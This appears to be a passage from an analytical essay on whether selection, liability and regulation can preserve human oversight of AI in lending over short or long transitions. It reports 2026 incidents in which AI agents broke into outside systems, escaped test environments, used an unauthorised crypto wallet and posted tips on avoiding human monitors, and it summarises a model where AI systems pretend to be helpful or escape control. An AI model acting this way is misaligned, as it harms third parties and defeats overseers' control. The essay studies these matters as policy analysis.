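With a gap of 0.02, a single failure is enough to raise the overseen share above its starting level. The overseen share therefore rises in about 10% of short transitions and 45% of long ones. In the other 55% of long transitions, no failure occurs and the lenders without oversight keep the share they gained. With a gap of 0.10, the overseen share ends above 90% only if there are two failures in thirty years. That happens about 12% of the time, so the chance of oversight gaining share is hardly better in a long transition than in a short one.

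Because the lenders without officers fail together, their failures reduce the group's growth more than separate failures would. If each had a separate 2% chance of losing 80% of its business, the group would lose about 1.6% every year, like any other running cost. When they all fail in the same year, the expected loss is the same, but it lowers the group's average logarithmic growth by 0.032 instead of 0.016, because a group that has lost 80% must grow fivefold to recover.

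Lo and Zhao expect AI systems to fail together because copies of a model share weights, data and hardware. A fault in the weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown could stop all of them. But Lo and Zhao note that there is no record of such failures to estimate their frequency from, so 2% is only a round number.

### How much independence selection favours

Officers are little help in a shutdown if they cannot judge a loan without the system. In an appendix to their coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would preserve people's ability to manage without AI.

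In their model, people either keep that ability or come to rely on AI. Someone who relies on AI leaves one descendant in a normal generation, and someone who stays independent leaves 1 − c, where c is the cost of independence. With probability p per human generation, AI fails, and then only independent people leave any descendants. In each family line, members stay independent with an inherited probability f. The line's average logarithmic growth per generation is

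p·ln[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c·f)

Raising f slightly increases the first term at the rate p/f and reduces the second at the rate (1 − p)·c/(1 − c·f). The two effects balance at

f* = p/c

capped at one if p is larger than c.

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.1, selection favours a line in which one third of the members are independent. Its average logarithmic growth is about −0.24 per generation, compared with −0.36 if everyone is independent and −0.35 if only 5% are. A line with no independent members grows fastest until the first failure, which ends it.

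A lender with many branches has a similar choice. Suppose that keeping the ability to lend without AI costs a branch 10% of its business each year, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that closes every branch without that ability. Selection then favours lenders that keep the ability in 20% of their branches. If it costs 2% instead, selection favours lenders that keep it in all of them. The length of the transition does not affect these shares, but a longer transition makes it more likely that a failure occurs before it ends.

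The favoured share may still be too small for people to control AI. Lo and Zhao assume that people can penalise AI systems that serve only themselves, in proportion to the share of people who are independent. In their example, a fully independent population could cut such a system's replication by 50%, while serving people reduces an AI system's replication by 20%. The penalty must therefore exceed 20% before helpful systems outgrow selfish ones, which requires more than 40% of people to be independent. If one third are independent, the penalty is only about 17%.

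Whether selection favours 40% depends on how often AI fails in a human generation. If the chance of failure in each AI generation is p_F, and a human generation contains M AI generations, then

p = 1 − (1 − p_F)^M

With c = 0.3, the favoured share exceeds 40% when p exceeds 0.12. If 1% of AI generations bring a failure, this requires at least 13 AI generations per human generation. If only 0.2% do, it requires 64. Lo and Zhao estimate the current number at 25 to 120. The threshold of 13 is therefore easy to meet, but 64 would need a new AI generation about every five months. If a slower transition stretched each AI generation to a year, people would see fewer failures in a lifetime, and selection would favour less independence.

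Lo and Zhao found the reverse for AI systems that receive no reward for helping people, where more generations meant a faster loss of alignment. The model is a poor guide to births during the transition, because even thirty years is only about one human generation. It applies by analogy to organisations, which can grow or fail much faster.

The assumption that dependent people leave no descendants in a failure is very strong. Lo and Zhao's general formula for mixed behaviour makes it possible to relax it. If dependent people still leave a fraction k of their normal number, the favoured share becomes

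f* = p/c − (1 − p)·k/(1 − c − k)

or zero if this is negative, as long as k is below 1 − c. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, a k of 0.1 lowers the favoured share from 33% to 18%, and a k of about 0.19 lowers it to zero. Even a failure that destroyed four fifths of the dependent population would then be too mild for selection to preserve any independence.

### Long periods without a failure

A safeguard against a rare disaster doesn't help those who drop it before the disaster comes. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once an eon. Shielding makes an animal immune but raises its energy needs by 1%. Between flares, unshielded animals outcompete shielded ones until only a few new mutants have shields. These mutants survive the next flare and repopulate the planet, their descendants lose their shields, and the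 cycle repeats. If a flare comes when there are unusually few mutants, the species dies out. Shielding every animal would prevent this, but between flares each animal does better without a shield.

Lenders face a shorter wait for a failure, averaging fifty years at a 2% chance per year. Over that time, a growth gap of 0.02 lowers the overseen share from 90% to 77%, while a gap of 0.10 lowers it to 6%. Copying can lower it faster. In the earlier illustration, where overseen lenders often copied rivals that had no officers, the overseen share falls to about 1% in 13 years. A thirty-year transition has a 23% chance of a failure within those 13 years and a 22% chance that the first failure comes later. So in nearly half of the thirty-year transitions that have a failure, the first one would come when hardly any overseen lenders were left to benefit.

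One of Lo and Zhao's simulations shows a similar pattern. Six types of AI system, from entirely helpful to entirely selfish, competed for 200 AI generations, with a 5% chance of failure in each. The entirely selfish type disappeared at the first failure, because people restored only helpful systems. But the less helpful of the remaining types became more common whenever a long time passed without another failure.

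Unlike animals, boards can foresee a failure. Foresight helps only if their investors will tolerate lower profits for decades, or if boards can wait for a warning and still find trained officers. After a failure, the surviving lenders could also copy the few that had kept their officers, provided there were enough officers to train new ones.

Alexander's way out of the cycle is a set of rules that binds every member of a group. The cells of a body, for example, share a genetic code and an immune system that destroys cells which multiply at the body's expense. A network of cooperative banks could similarly share losses and expel any member that dismissed its officers. No bank in the network could then gain by being the only one to cancel its insurance. But the whole network would still grow more slowly than its competitors until a failure came, so it would face the same timing problem as a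 single bank. A rule that covers every competitor would remove the problem, if governments can keep one in force.

### What protects careless organisations

So far, the lender that dismissed its officers has paid for the failure itself. Suppose officers cost a lender $4 million a year more than they save in ordinary years, but prevent a $500 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. They prevent an average of $10 million in losses a year, which is more than they cost, so keeping them makes sense if the lender would bear the full loss, but often it would not.

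- Harm may fall on outsiders. If $400 million of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the lender and cannot make it pay, the officers save the lender only $2 million a year, and it does better without them.
- Limited liability caps what shareholders lose. If they have $50 million in the lender, the officers save them at most $1 million a year. The lender itself can still go bankrupt, so selection still removes it. But by then its owners may have taken out years of extra profit, which they can use to start another lender without officers.
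- Governments or other firms may rescue it. Rescues are most likely when many lenders fail together, which is exactly when the insurance was supposed to pay.
- A shared model may fail for careful lenders too. If their officers judge loans from the system's summaries, or if the defaults start a panic, overseen lenders may lose as much business as the rest. K is then 1, and the failure does nothing for oversight.

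If a rescue halves the losses of lenders without officers from 80% to 40%, K falls from 5 to about 1.7. The yearly cost at which oversight breaks even then falls by more than two thirds, from 0.032 to 0.010.

### Accidents with trading software

Financial firms have long let software make decisions faster than anyone can follow. By 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran old code, which that day sent out millions of unintended orders and cost Knight more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

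Knight bore this loss itself because regulators let nearly all of the trades stand. Outside investors rescued the company within days, in a deal that left its existing shareholders with less than a third of it, and it merged with a competitor the next year. This is close to what the insurance argument predicts for a careless firm.

Human oversight protects a firm only if the overseers know what to do, however, and it did not help Knight much. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. When employees later stepped in, they made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

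A year later, a fault at Goldman Sachs sent out thousands of mispriced options orders. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced a possible loss of about $500 million to about $38 million. Goldman was also large enough to survive the full loss. The two firms' similar mistakes therefore had very different effects, for reasons unrelated to how carefully either had supervised its software.

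Failures of shared models do even less to favour those who keep oversight. In August 2007, many investment funds that used similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had sold quickly, which moved prices against everyone with similar holdings. Prices recovered sharply on 10 August. Managers who had overridden their models and sold before then had locked in their losses, while those who left the models alone got much of the money back.

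None of these accidents brought back human approval of each trade. Firms and exchanges instead relied more on automatic limits and switches that halt trading, which are cheaper safeguards than human reviewers.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Knight's software lost the firm's own money, whereas most of the direct harm from the AI agent incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 fell on others. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

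OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face did much of the investigation itself. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). The company instead ran an open model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power for security research. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

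Other outsiders were also affected. Fortune (2026) described a community wiki to which AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. The wiki's moderators had to delete the pages. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in June an OpenAI model made a purchase with a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it.

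OpenAI's customers had less reason to leave. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked. The agents had been running in tests, without the safeguards that customers get.

Besides the pauses and extra monitoring, the company also paid to review past agent activity. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) put that spending at $500,000 a day. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) implies revenue of about $109 million a day, so the review took less than half a percent of revenue. The computing power that Hugging Face wanted was worth about one day's revenue.

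Sales figures don't clearly show that OpenAI lost market share because of the incidents. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, when the first incidents became public. Revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links this to the poor reception of a new model and describes strong competitors, but doesn't mention the incidents as a cause. Some customers may have left over safety without anyone reporting it, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of a disappointing product.

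Buyers who wanted a developer with a clean record would also have struggled to find one among the leaders. Cross reports that models from Anthropic and Google had broken out of test environments too, and reached real systems at three outside companies. When all the main competitors have similar failures, those failures give buyers little reason to choose one over another.

Late discovery further weakens selection in favour of oversight. Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. If a round of competition lasts three months, any penalty came at least one round late. The incidents led OpenAI to add safeguards but apparently did not shift business to a more careful rival.

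Courts could make developers bear more of the harm, but blame is hard to assign. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), a lawyer explained that an agent has no legal personality and cannot intend anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention or knowledge. OpenAI discovered the break-in around 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. By the end of that month, the company had faced no penalty.

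In California, defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that a public interest law group sued OpenAI there in September over the Hugging Face intrusion, accusing the company of making others bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. The group asked for an injunction against further intrusions. An injunction could make carelessness more expensive in future, but it would not repay Hugging Face for the intrusion that has already happened.

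## Whether regulation can hold for decades

A law can bind every competitor, whereas a court order against one careless company leaves its rivals free to continue as before. If all lenders must have a loan officer review each application, they all pay for officers, and none can gain by dismissing theirs. The selection coefficient against oversight falls to zero, so cumulative selection is also zero, whether the transition lasts five years or thirty.

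Lenders would still compete on anything the rule leaves open, including how little they spend on officers. If the law requires only a signature, a lender that pays for ten-second reviews will grow faster than one that pays for careful ones. Some borrowers may also turn to credit the rule doesn't cover, such as a shop's instalment plan. A rule therefore protects only the kind of review that inspectors can check in the businesses it covers.

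### When breaking the rule pays

A lender that cares only about money will obey the rule if

q × F > B

Here B is what the lender would save each year by dropping its officers, F is the fine for doing so, and q is the yearly chance that inspectors catch the lender. If q is 20%, inspectors take five years on average to catch a lender. A saving of 2% of yearly revenue adds up to 10% in that time, so the fine has to exceed 10% of yearly revenue. If better AI raises the saving to 10%, the fine has to exceed 50%.

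| Yearly saving (share of revenue) | Fine needed if inspectors catch 6% a year | 20% a year | 80% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 167% | 50% | 12.5% |

A fine that works early in the transition can therefore fail later. Suppose the saving rises evenly from 2% to 10% during the transition and q stays at 20%. Legislators would have to raise the fine by 8 percentage points of revenue a year in a five-year transition, but by only 1.3 points a year in a thirty-year one. This favours the longer transition, as long as legislators keep raising the fine for thirty years.

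Few lenders could pay half a year's revenue, so very large fines may deter less than they seem to. Better inspection is more promising. Inspectors could, for example, submit test applications with mistakes that any attentive officer would notice.

New York City shows how few violations regulators may detect. Since 2023, the city has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Its enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one that was noncompliant. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to their December 2025 report. If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6%. Violations of a law requiring human review would probably be harder to detect, because inspectors can look up an audit on a website but would have to watch a loan officer at work.

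### How long a rule lasts

A rule can end by repeal, or stay on the books while exemptions and weak enforcement remove its effect. If the chance of either is r each year, the rule still works after T years with probability

(1 − r)^T

With r at 3%, that is about 86% after five years and 40% after thirty. With r at 1%, it is 95% and 74%.

A rule is worth having even if it will probably fail. If its chance of failing is 3% a year, a thirty-year transition would average about ten and a half years without it, and a five-year transition about five months. If s is 0.10 whenever the rule is absent, cumulative selection over thirty years averages about 1.06, compared with 3 without any rule. Cumulative selection of 1.06 would reduce an overseen share of 90% to about 76%, while 3 would reduce it to about 31%.

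The formula assumes the same risk of repeal every calendar year. If the risk comes instead from each new generation of AI giving lenders a fresh reason to campaign for repeal, the length of the transition matters much less. With ten generations in either transition and a 5% risk in each generation, the rule has a 60% chance of lasting to the end.

Legislators can also bring a rule back. If a failed rule has a 10% chance of returning each year, the chance that a rule is in force at the end is about 88% for the five-year transition and 77% for the thirty-year one. A restored rule does less good if nobody still knows how to review a file.

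### Human roles that the law has protected

Governments have often required people to stay in jobs that machines were taking over.

| Rule | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks ahead of each road locomotive (Britain) | 1865–1896 | Parliament exempted light motor vehicles |
| Minimum crews on freight trains (Washington State) | 1911–1966 | Voters repealed it |
| A flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds (United States) | 1948–1965 | Regulators replaced it with a test of workload |
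| Attendants pump the petrol (Oregon) | 1951–2023 | Legislators loosened it in steps, then ended it |
| At least two pilots on airliners (United States) | since at least 1964 | Still in force |
| Two-person crews on most trains (United States) | since 2024 | A federal appeals court upheld it in 2026 |

Britain dropped its rule because having a person walk in front, which had been a nuisance for steam engines that could barely do ten miles an hour, made cars useless. The flight engineer's job, by contrast, disappeared because better instruments and computers took over monitoring the engines, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets.

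The second pilot has lasted longer, partly because the role is still clearly useful when the other pilot falls ill. Aircraft makers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that it could not show that this would be as safe in today's cockpits as current practice. Pilots' unions also oppose the change, and many passengers would dislike it. The two-pilot rule is therefore weak evidence that law can preserve a role after it has stopped being useful.

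Crew-size rules for trains are a harder test because railways have wanted smaller crews for decades. Washington's voters repealed the state's crew-size law after diesel engines had replaced steam and the railways had campaigned against paying for workers they no longer needed. In 2013 an oil train left unattended by its one-person crew rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019, and adopted it in 2024 under another president. Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule* reports that a divided court found the agency's safety reasons adequate and rejected the industry's claim of government overreach.

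The court's decision does not stop the agency from repealing the rule. The agency must remove ten regulations for each new one, its deputy head says (Progressive Railroading, *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says*, 2025). The agency had 57 deregulatory efforts under way in June 2025. Legislators have since asked it to keep its certification requirements for train dispatchers and signal workers (Progressive Railroading, *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*).

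Even very old precautions can come up for review. School buses have had to stop at railway crossings since the 1930s. The US transport department now proposes to drop this requirement at many crossings (Benincasa 2026, *School buses, hazmats, would no longer have to stop at many railroad*).

All four rules that ended had lasted more than five years, and three had lasted more than thirty. This does not give a reliable failure rate, since people tend to remember the rules that lasted. Technology also changed more slowly in most of these industries than AI is changing now. The flight engineer rule, which faced the fastest technical progress of the four, lasted only 17 years. Oregon's attendant rule lasted 72 years, in a local trade where few drivers would cross a state line to fill a tank and the attendants made no important decisions.

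### How companies and neglect weaken a rule

Companies that save money by replacing people with AI can spend some of it on changing the law, and weaker rules then let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence governments and culture for decades. Employers already have an incentive to replace workers, because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people, and using AI involves few comparable costs.

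A rule that covers every lender slows this feedback, since no lender can increase its profits by dropping its officers. Lenders with large review departments may defend the rule, because it keeps out newcomers that would undercut them. But pressure can also come from outside the industry. AI developers would sell more software if lenders had no officers, and companies in unregulated industries could use their profits to campaign against human oversight in general. A longer transition gives these companies more years to accumulate profits.

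Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using the state to protect people from markets makes people more dependent on the state, which may also stop needing their work. A law on loan officers therefore depends on people keeping their authority in parliaments and courts.

A rule can weaken without any lobbying if legislators neglect to update it. A law that requires an officer to approve each loan, for example, may not cover an AI agent that changes a customer's credit limit every hour. Legislators might have time for one revision in a five-year transition and six in a thirty-year transition, but in the longer transition a missed revision would also leave the gap in the law open for longer.

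*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates how institutions lose the ability to judge for themselves. Without safeguards, the loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving attention for important but unexciting problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. On these figures, a five-year transition would end before the loss became irreversible, while a thirty-year one might not, even with the safeguards. However, the simulation starts with AI that already has general human ability, and its timescales come from its assumptions rather than from records of real institutions, so they are a poor basis for choosing a transition length.

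The same paper recommends stronger protection, such as constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions, though it acknowledges that this would be slow and wasteful. Such rules might last longer than ordinary laws because a simple majority could not repeal them, but they would also be harder to update for the same reason.

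### Review that exists only on paper

Competition favours the cheapest form of compliance, which for human oversight is often an officer who approves everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. European law, for example, calls for overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

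Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. For instance, because an official will check the results, a government might approve software it would otherwise have rejected.

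Suppose inspectors would catch a lender with no officers 80% of the time, but catch one whose officers approve everything only 5% of the time. A fine of 10% of revenue would then deter the lender from dismissing its officers, even if dismissing them saved almost 8% of revenue. But the same fine would not deter careless review that saved more than 0.5%. The number of officers would hold steady for decades, and official statistics would show no loss of oversight.

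### Moving to another jurisdiction

A lender can also avoid a strict rule by moving. In a *race to the bottom*, governments weaken their rules to attract or keep businesses. This happened with American credit cards after 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit on interest rates in 1980, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and Delaware soon changed its law to compete. Other states' limits no longer protected residents who borrowed from a bank in South Dakota.

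Competition can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect*. Congress allowed California to have stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and manufacturers had to meet them to sell cars there. Other states later adopted California's standards, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national ones. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict standard may support its spread, because it puts their rivals at a disadvantage.

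California's limits covered every car sold in the state, wherever it was made, whereas the interest limits depended on the bank's location, which the bank could change. A human oversight law is therefore much more likely to last if it covers every decision about a resident, including decisions by foreign lenders.

Even such a law may not spread as California's did. Designing and building two versions of a car is expensive, so manufacturers have a reason to use the stricter design everywhere. But a lender can easily employ loan officers in one country and let software decide in another. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that one market's rules spread abroad only when companies find it too difficult or expensive to treat markets separately. Companies can usually limit human review to one country, so a country can probably protect it at home but should not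 expect other countries to follow.

In shipping, both pressures act on rules about people. Many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid their home countries' rules on crews and wages. Since 1982, European port authorities have cooperated to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. Inspectors can board a ship in port, but a regulator may have no access to a foreign lender's records.

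### The European Union's oversight law

The European Union has the most detailed general law on human oversight of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law's high-risk category includes credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely.

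This does not require a person to approve every loan. The law requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. Two competent people must then confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A lender might comply by having a few well-trained officers monitor thousands of automated decisions and intervene when something looks wrong. That would protect people's power to stop the system more than the loan officer's job.

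The duty does not apply yet. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too expensive.

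The sixteen-month delay for credit scoring is more than a quarter of a five-year transition, but less than 5% of a thirty-year one. The new date is more than six and a half years after the proposal, so a five-year transition that began with the proposal would have ended before the duty applied. This is strong evidence that a very short transition can end before legislation takes effect, even when legislators start early.

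If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, the regulation also lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Lenders will probably replace such systems soon if AI improves quickly, but might use them for many years if it improves slowly. Companies now only have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original law required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

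Banks were pleased with the extra time (Clancy 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly delay the law. If so, the oversight duty is almost unchanged after its first serious challenge. But legislators have already postponed it once because of its cost, and they may do so again, since AI will probably have made human review look even more expensive by December 2027.

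The penalties also look too small for that future. Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €30 million. If inspectors catch 20% of violators a year, that fine would deter the bank only from violations that save it less than 0.6% of turnover. To deter a saving of 2%, inspectors would have to catch two thirds of violators, and even catching all of them would not deter a saving of 10%. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system, which might cost it more than the fine.

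Europe also has an older rule that is closer to a borrower's right to see a loan officer. France restricted decisions based only on automatic data processing in 1978, and the European Union adopted a similar restriction in 1995. The EU's current data protection law, in force since 2018, lets people ask for human intervention in many important automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this law to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. The principle has lasted more than four decades, through several generations of technology, partly because courts could apply broad wording to new systems. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU but loosened it in 2025, letting companies automate more kinds of decisions if people can still challenge the result.

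### American law

The United States has no general federal law that requires human oversight of AI. For example, a lender must tell an applicant why it refused a loan, but no person has to make or review the decision.

Some states go further. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from using software alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary; a doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would let people appeal harmful AI decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, with human review where technically feasible. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026.

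Opponents of these laws have tried to override them at the federal level. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have covered all of a five-year transition and a third of a thirty-year one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of them.

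Rules in many states are unlikely to all disappear for unrelated reasons. If ten states each had a rule with a 3% yearly risk of failure, at least one rule would almost certainly remain after thirty years. A federal override removes this protection, since a single vote in Congress could end all ten. An override could also strengthen oversight if the federal law required human review, because lenders could no longer avoid the rule by moving to another state.

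### Penalties that are too strong

Lo and Zhao show that a larger fine may not deter more when inspectors make mistakes, whereas in the simple enforcement condition it always does. Their model concerns AI systems that compete to replicate, not the firms that use them, and they suggest studying the role of those firms in further work.

In the model, people limit the replication of any AI system that they judge to be serving only itself. A system can respond in four ways. It can ignore the penalty, serve people, pretend to serve them, or escape to computers that people don't control. Serving people reduces replication by a fraction c, pretending by c_D and escaping by c_E. People misjudge honest and selfish systems with the same probability, ε. The penalty π is the fraction of its copies that a system loses when people judge it to be selfish. Serving people is the best response only if

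c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c))

If the penalty is below the lower limit, selfish systems do better to accept it. If it is above the upper limit, honest systems lose so much through mistaken penalties that systems do better by pretending or escaping. Lo and Zhao's example sets c at 0.10, ε at 0.10, c_D at 0.15 and c_E at 0.20, so the penalty must be between about 0.123 and 0.556. At 0.3, honest systems make 87% of the copies they could make with no costs or penalties, and pretenders make 85%. At 0.9, honest systems make only 82%, which is less than pretenders make.

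Other error rates in the same formulas show how much depends on good inspection.

| Chance of misjudging a system | Smallest penalty that works | Largest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | No upper limit |
| 10% | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 30% | None works | None works |

Lenders can similarly keep officers who approve everything, or move abroad. Inspectors could also make mistakes that hurt careful lenders. If a careful lender's officers agree with an excellent scoring system 99% of the time, an inspector could wrongly conclude that they never read the files. If the fine for this were ruinous, the lender might do better to have its officers overrule a few good decisions for show. Regulators who raise fines as AI improves should therefore improve their inspections first.

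Lo and Zhao also find that the gains from penalties can erode once people stop controlling which systems can replicate, because the remaining incentives then determine the systems' long-run behaviour. Systems that only pretended to serve people show their true behaviour as soon as the penalties end.

This result depends heavily on when people start to reward helpful systems. If they start before control ends, selection favours some alignment throughout. If they start later, helpful systems become rarer and then have to recover. Repealing an oversight law could have a similar effect. If s against oversight is 0.10 a year for ten years after repeal, and a new incentive then favours oversight by 0.05 a year, recovery takes another twenty years. Even a temporary law can therefore be very useful if governments use that time to make review cheaper or to make careless lenders pay for the harm they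 cause.

### Public resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate organised resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedbacks that would worsen the loss of human influence, but hardly any that would slow or reverse it. According to Jedlička, people who lose jobs or control over their lives will join unions, parties and protest movements, which can change how societies use AI. Countries with different institutions will also respond differently, so human influence is unlikely to decline uniformly worldwide.

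Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. People can react before they lose control, and a widely believed warning about disempowerment could help prevent it. This is a strong objection to any forecast that extends current trends for thirty years without accounting for elections, strikes or new laws.

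The history of resistance is mixed, though. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 did better. *Captain Swing* (Hobsbawm and Rudé, 1969) concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. A union with three-year contracts like theirs would have to defend such terms about ten times during a thirty-year transition.

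Polls suggest that many people would support slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

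These polls did not measure whether people would pay more for a loan to keep an officer in charge. Many who want slower AI might still choose the cheaper lender without contradicting themselves, because one borrower who pays extra has almost no effect on how banks work, whereas a general rule would make everyone share the cost. Politicians may still ignore support for such a rule if voters care much more about other issues, and a company that would save billions has more reason than a borrower to follow a bill through committee.

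Jedlička's argument makes a longer transition look safer, because movements often need years to form. The paper acknowledges that the movements' outcomes are hard to predict. The gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it, and a government that suppresses the unrest might strengthen the existing order for decades.

Delay also weakens the people with the most reason to resist. Unions helped defend the rules on pilots and train crews because their members did important work and could refuse to do it. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. But if lenders have already dismissed most of their loan officers, the few who remain cannot stop lending by striking or win many votes for a law that protects them.
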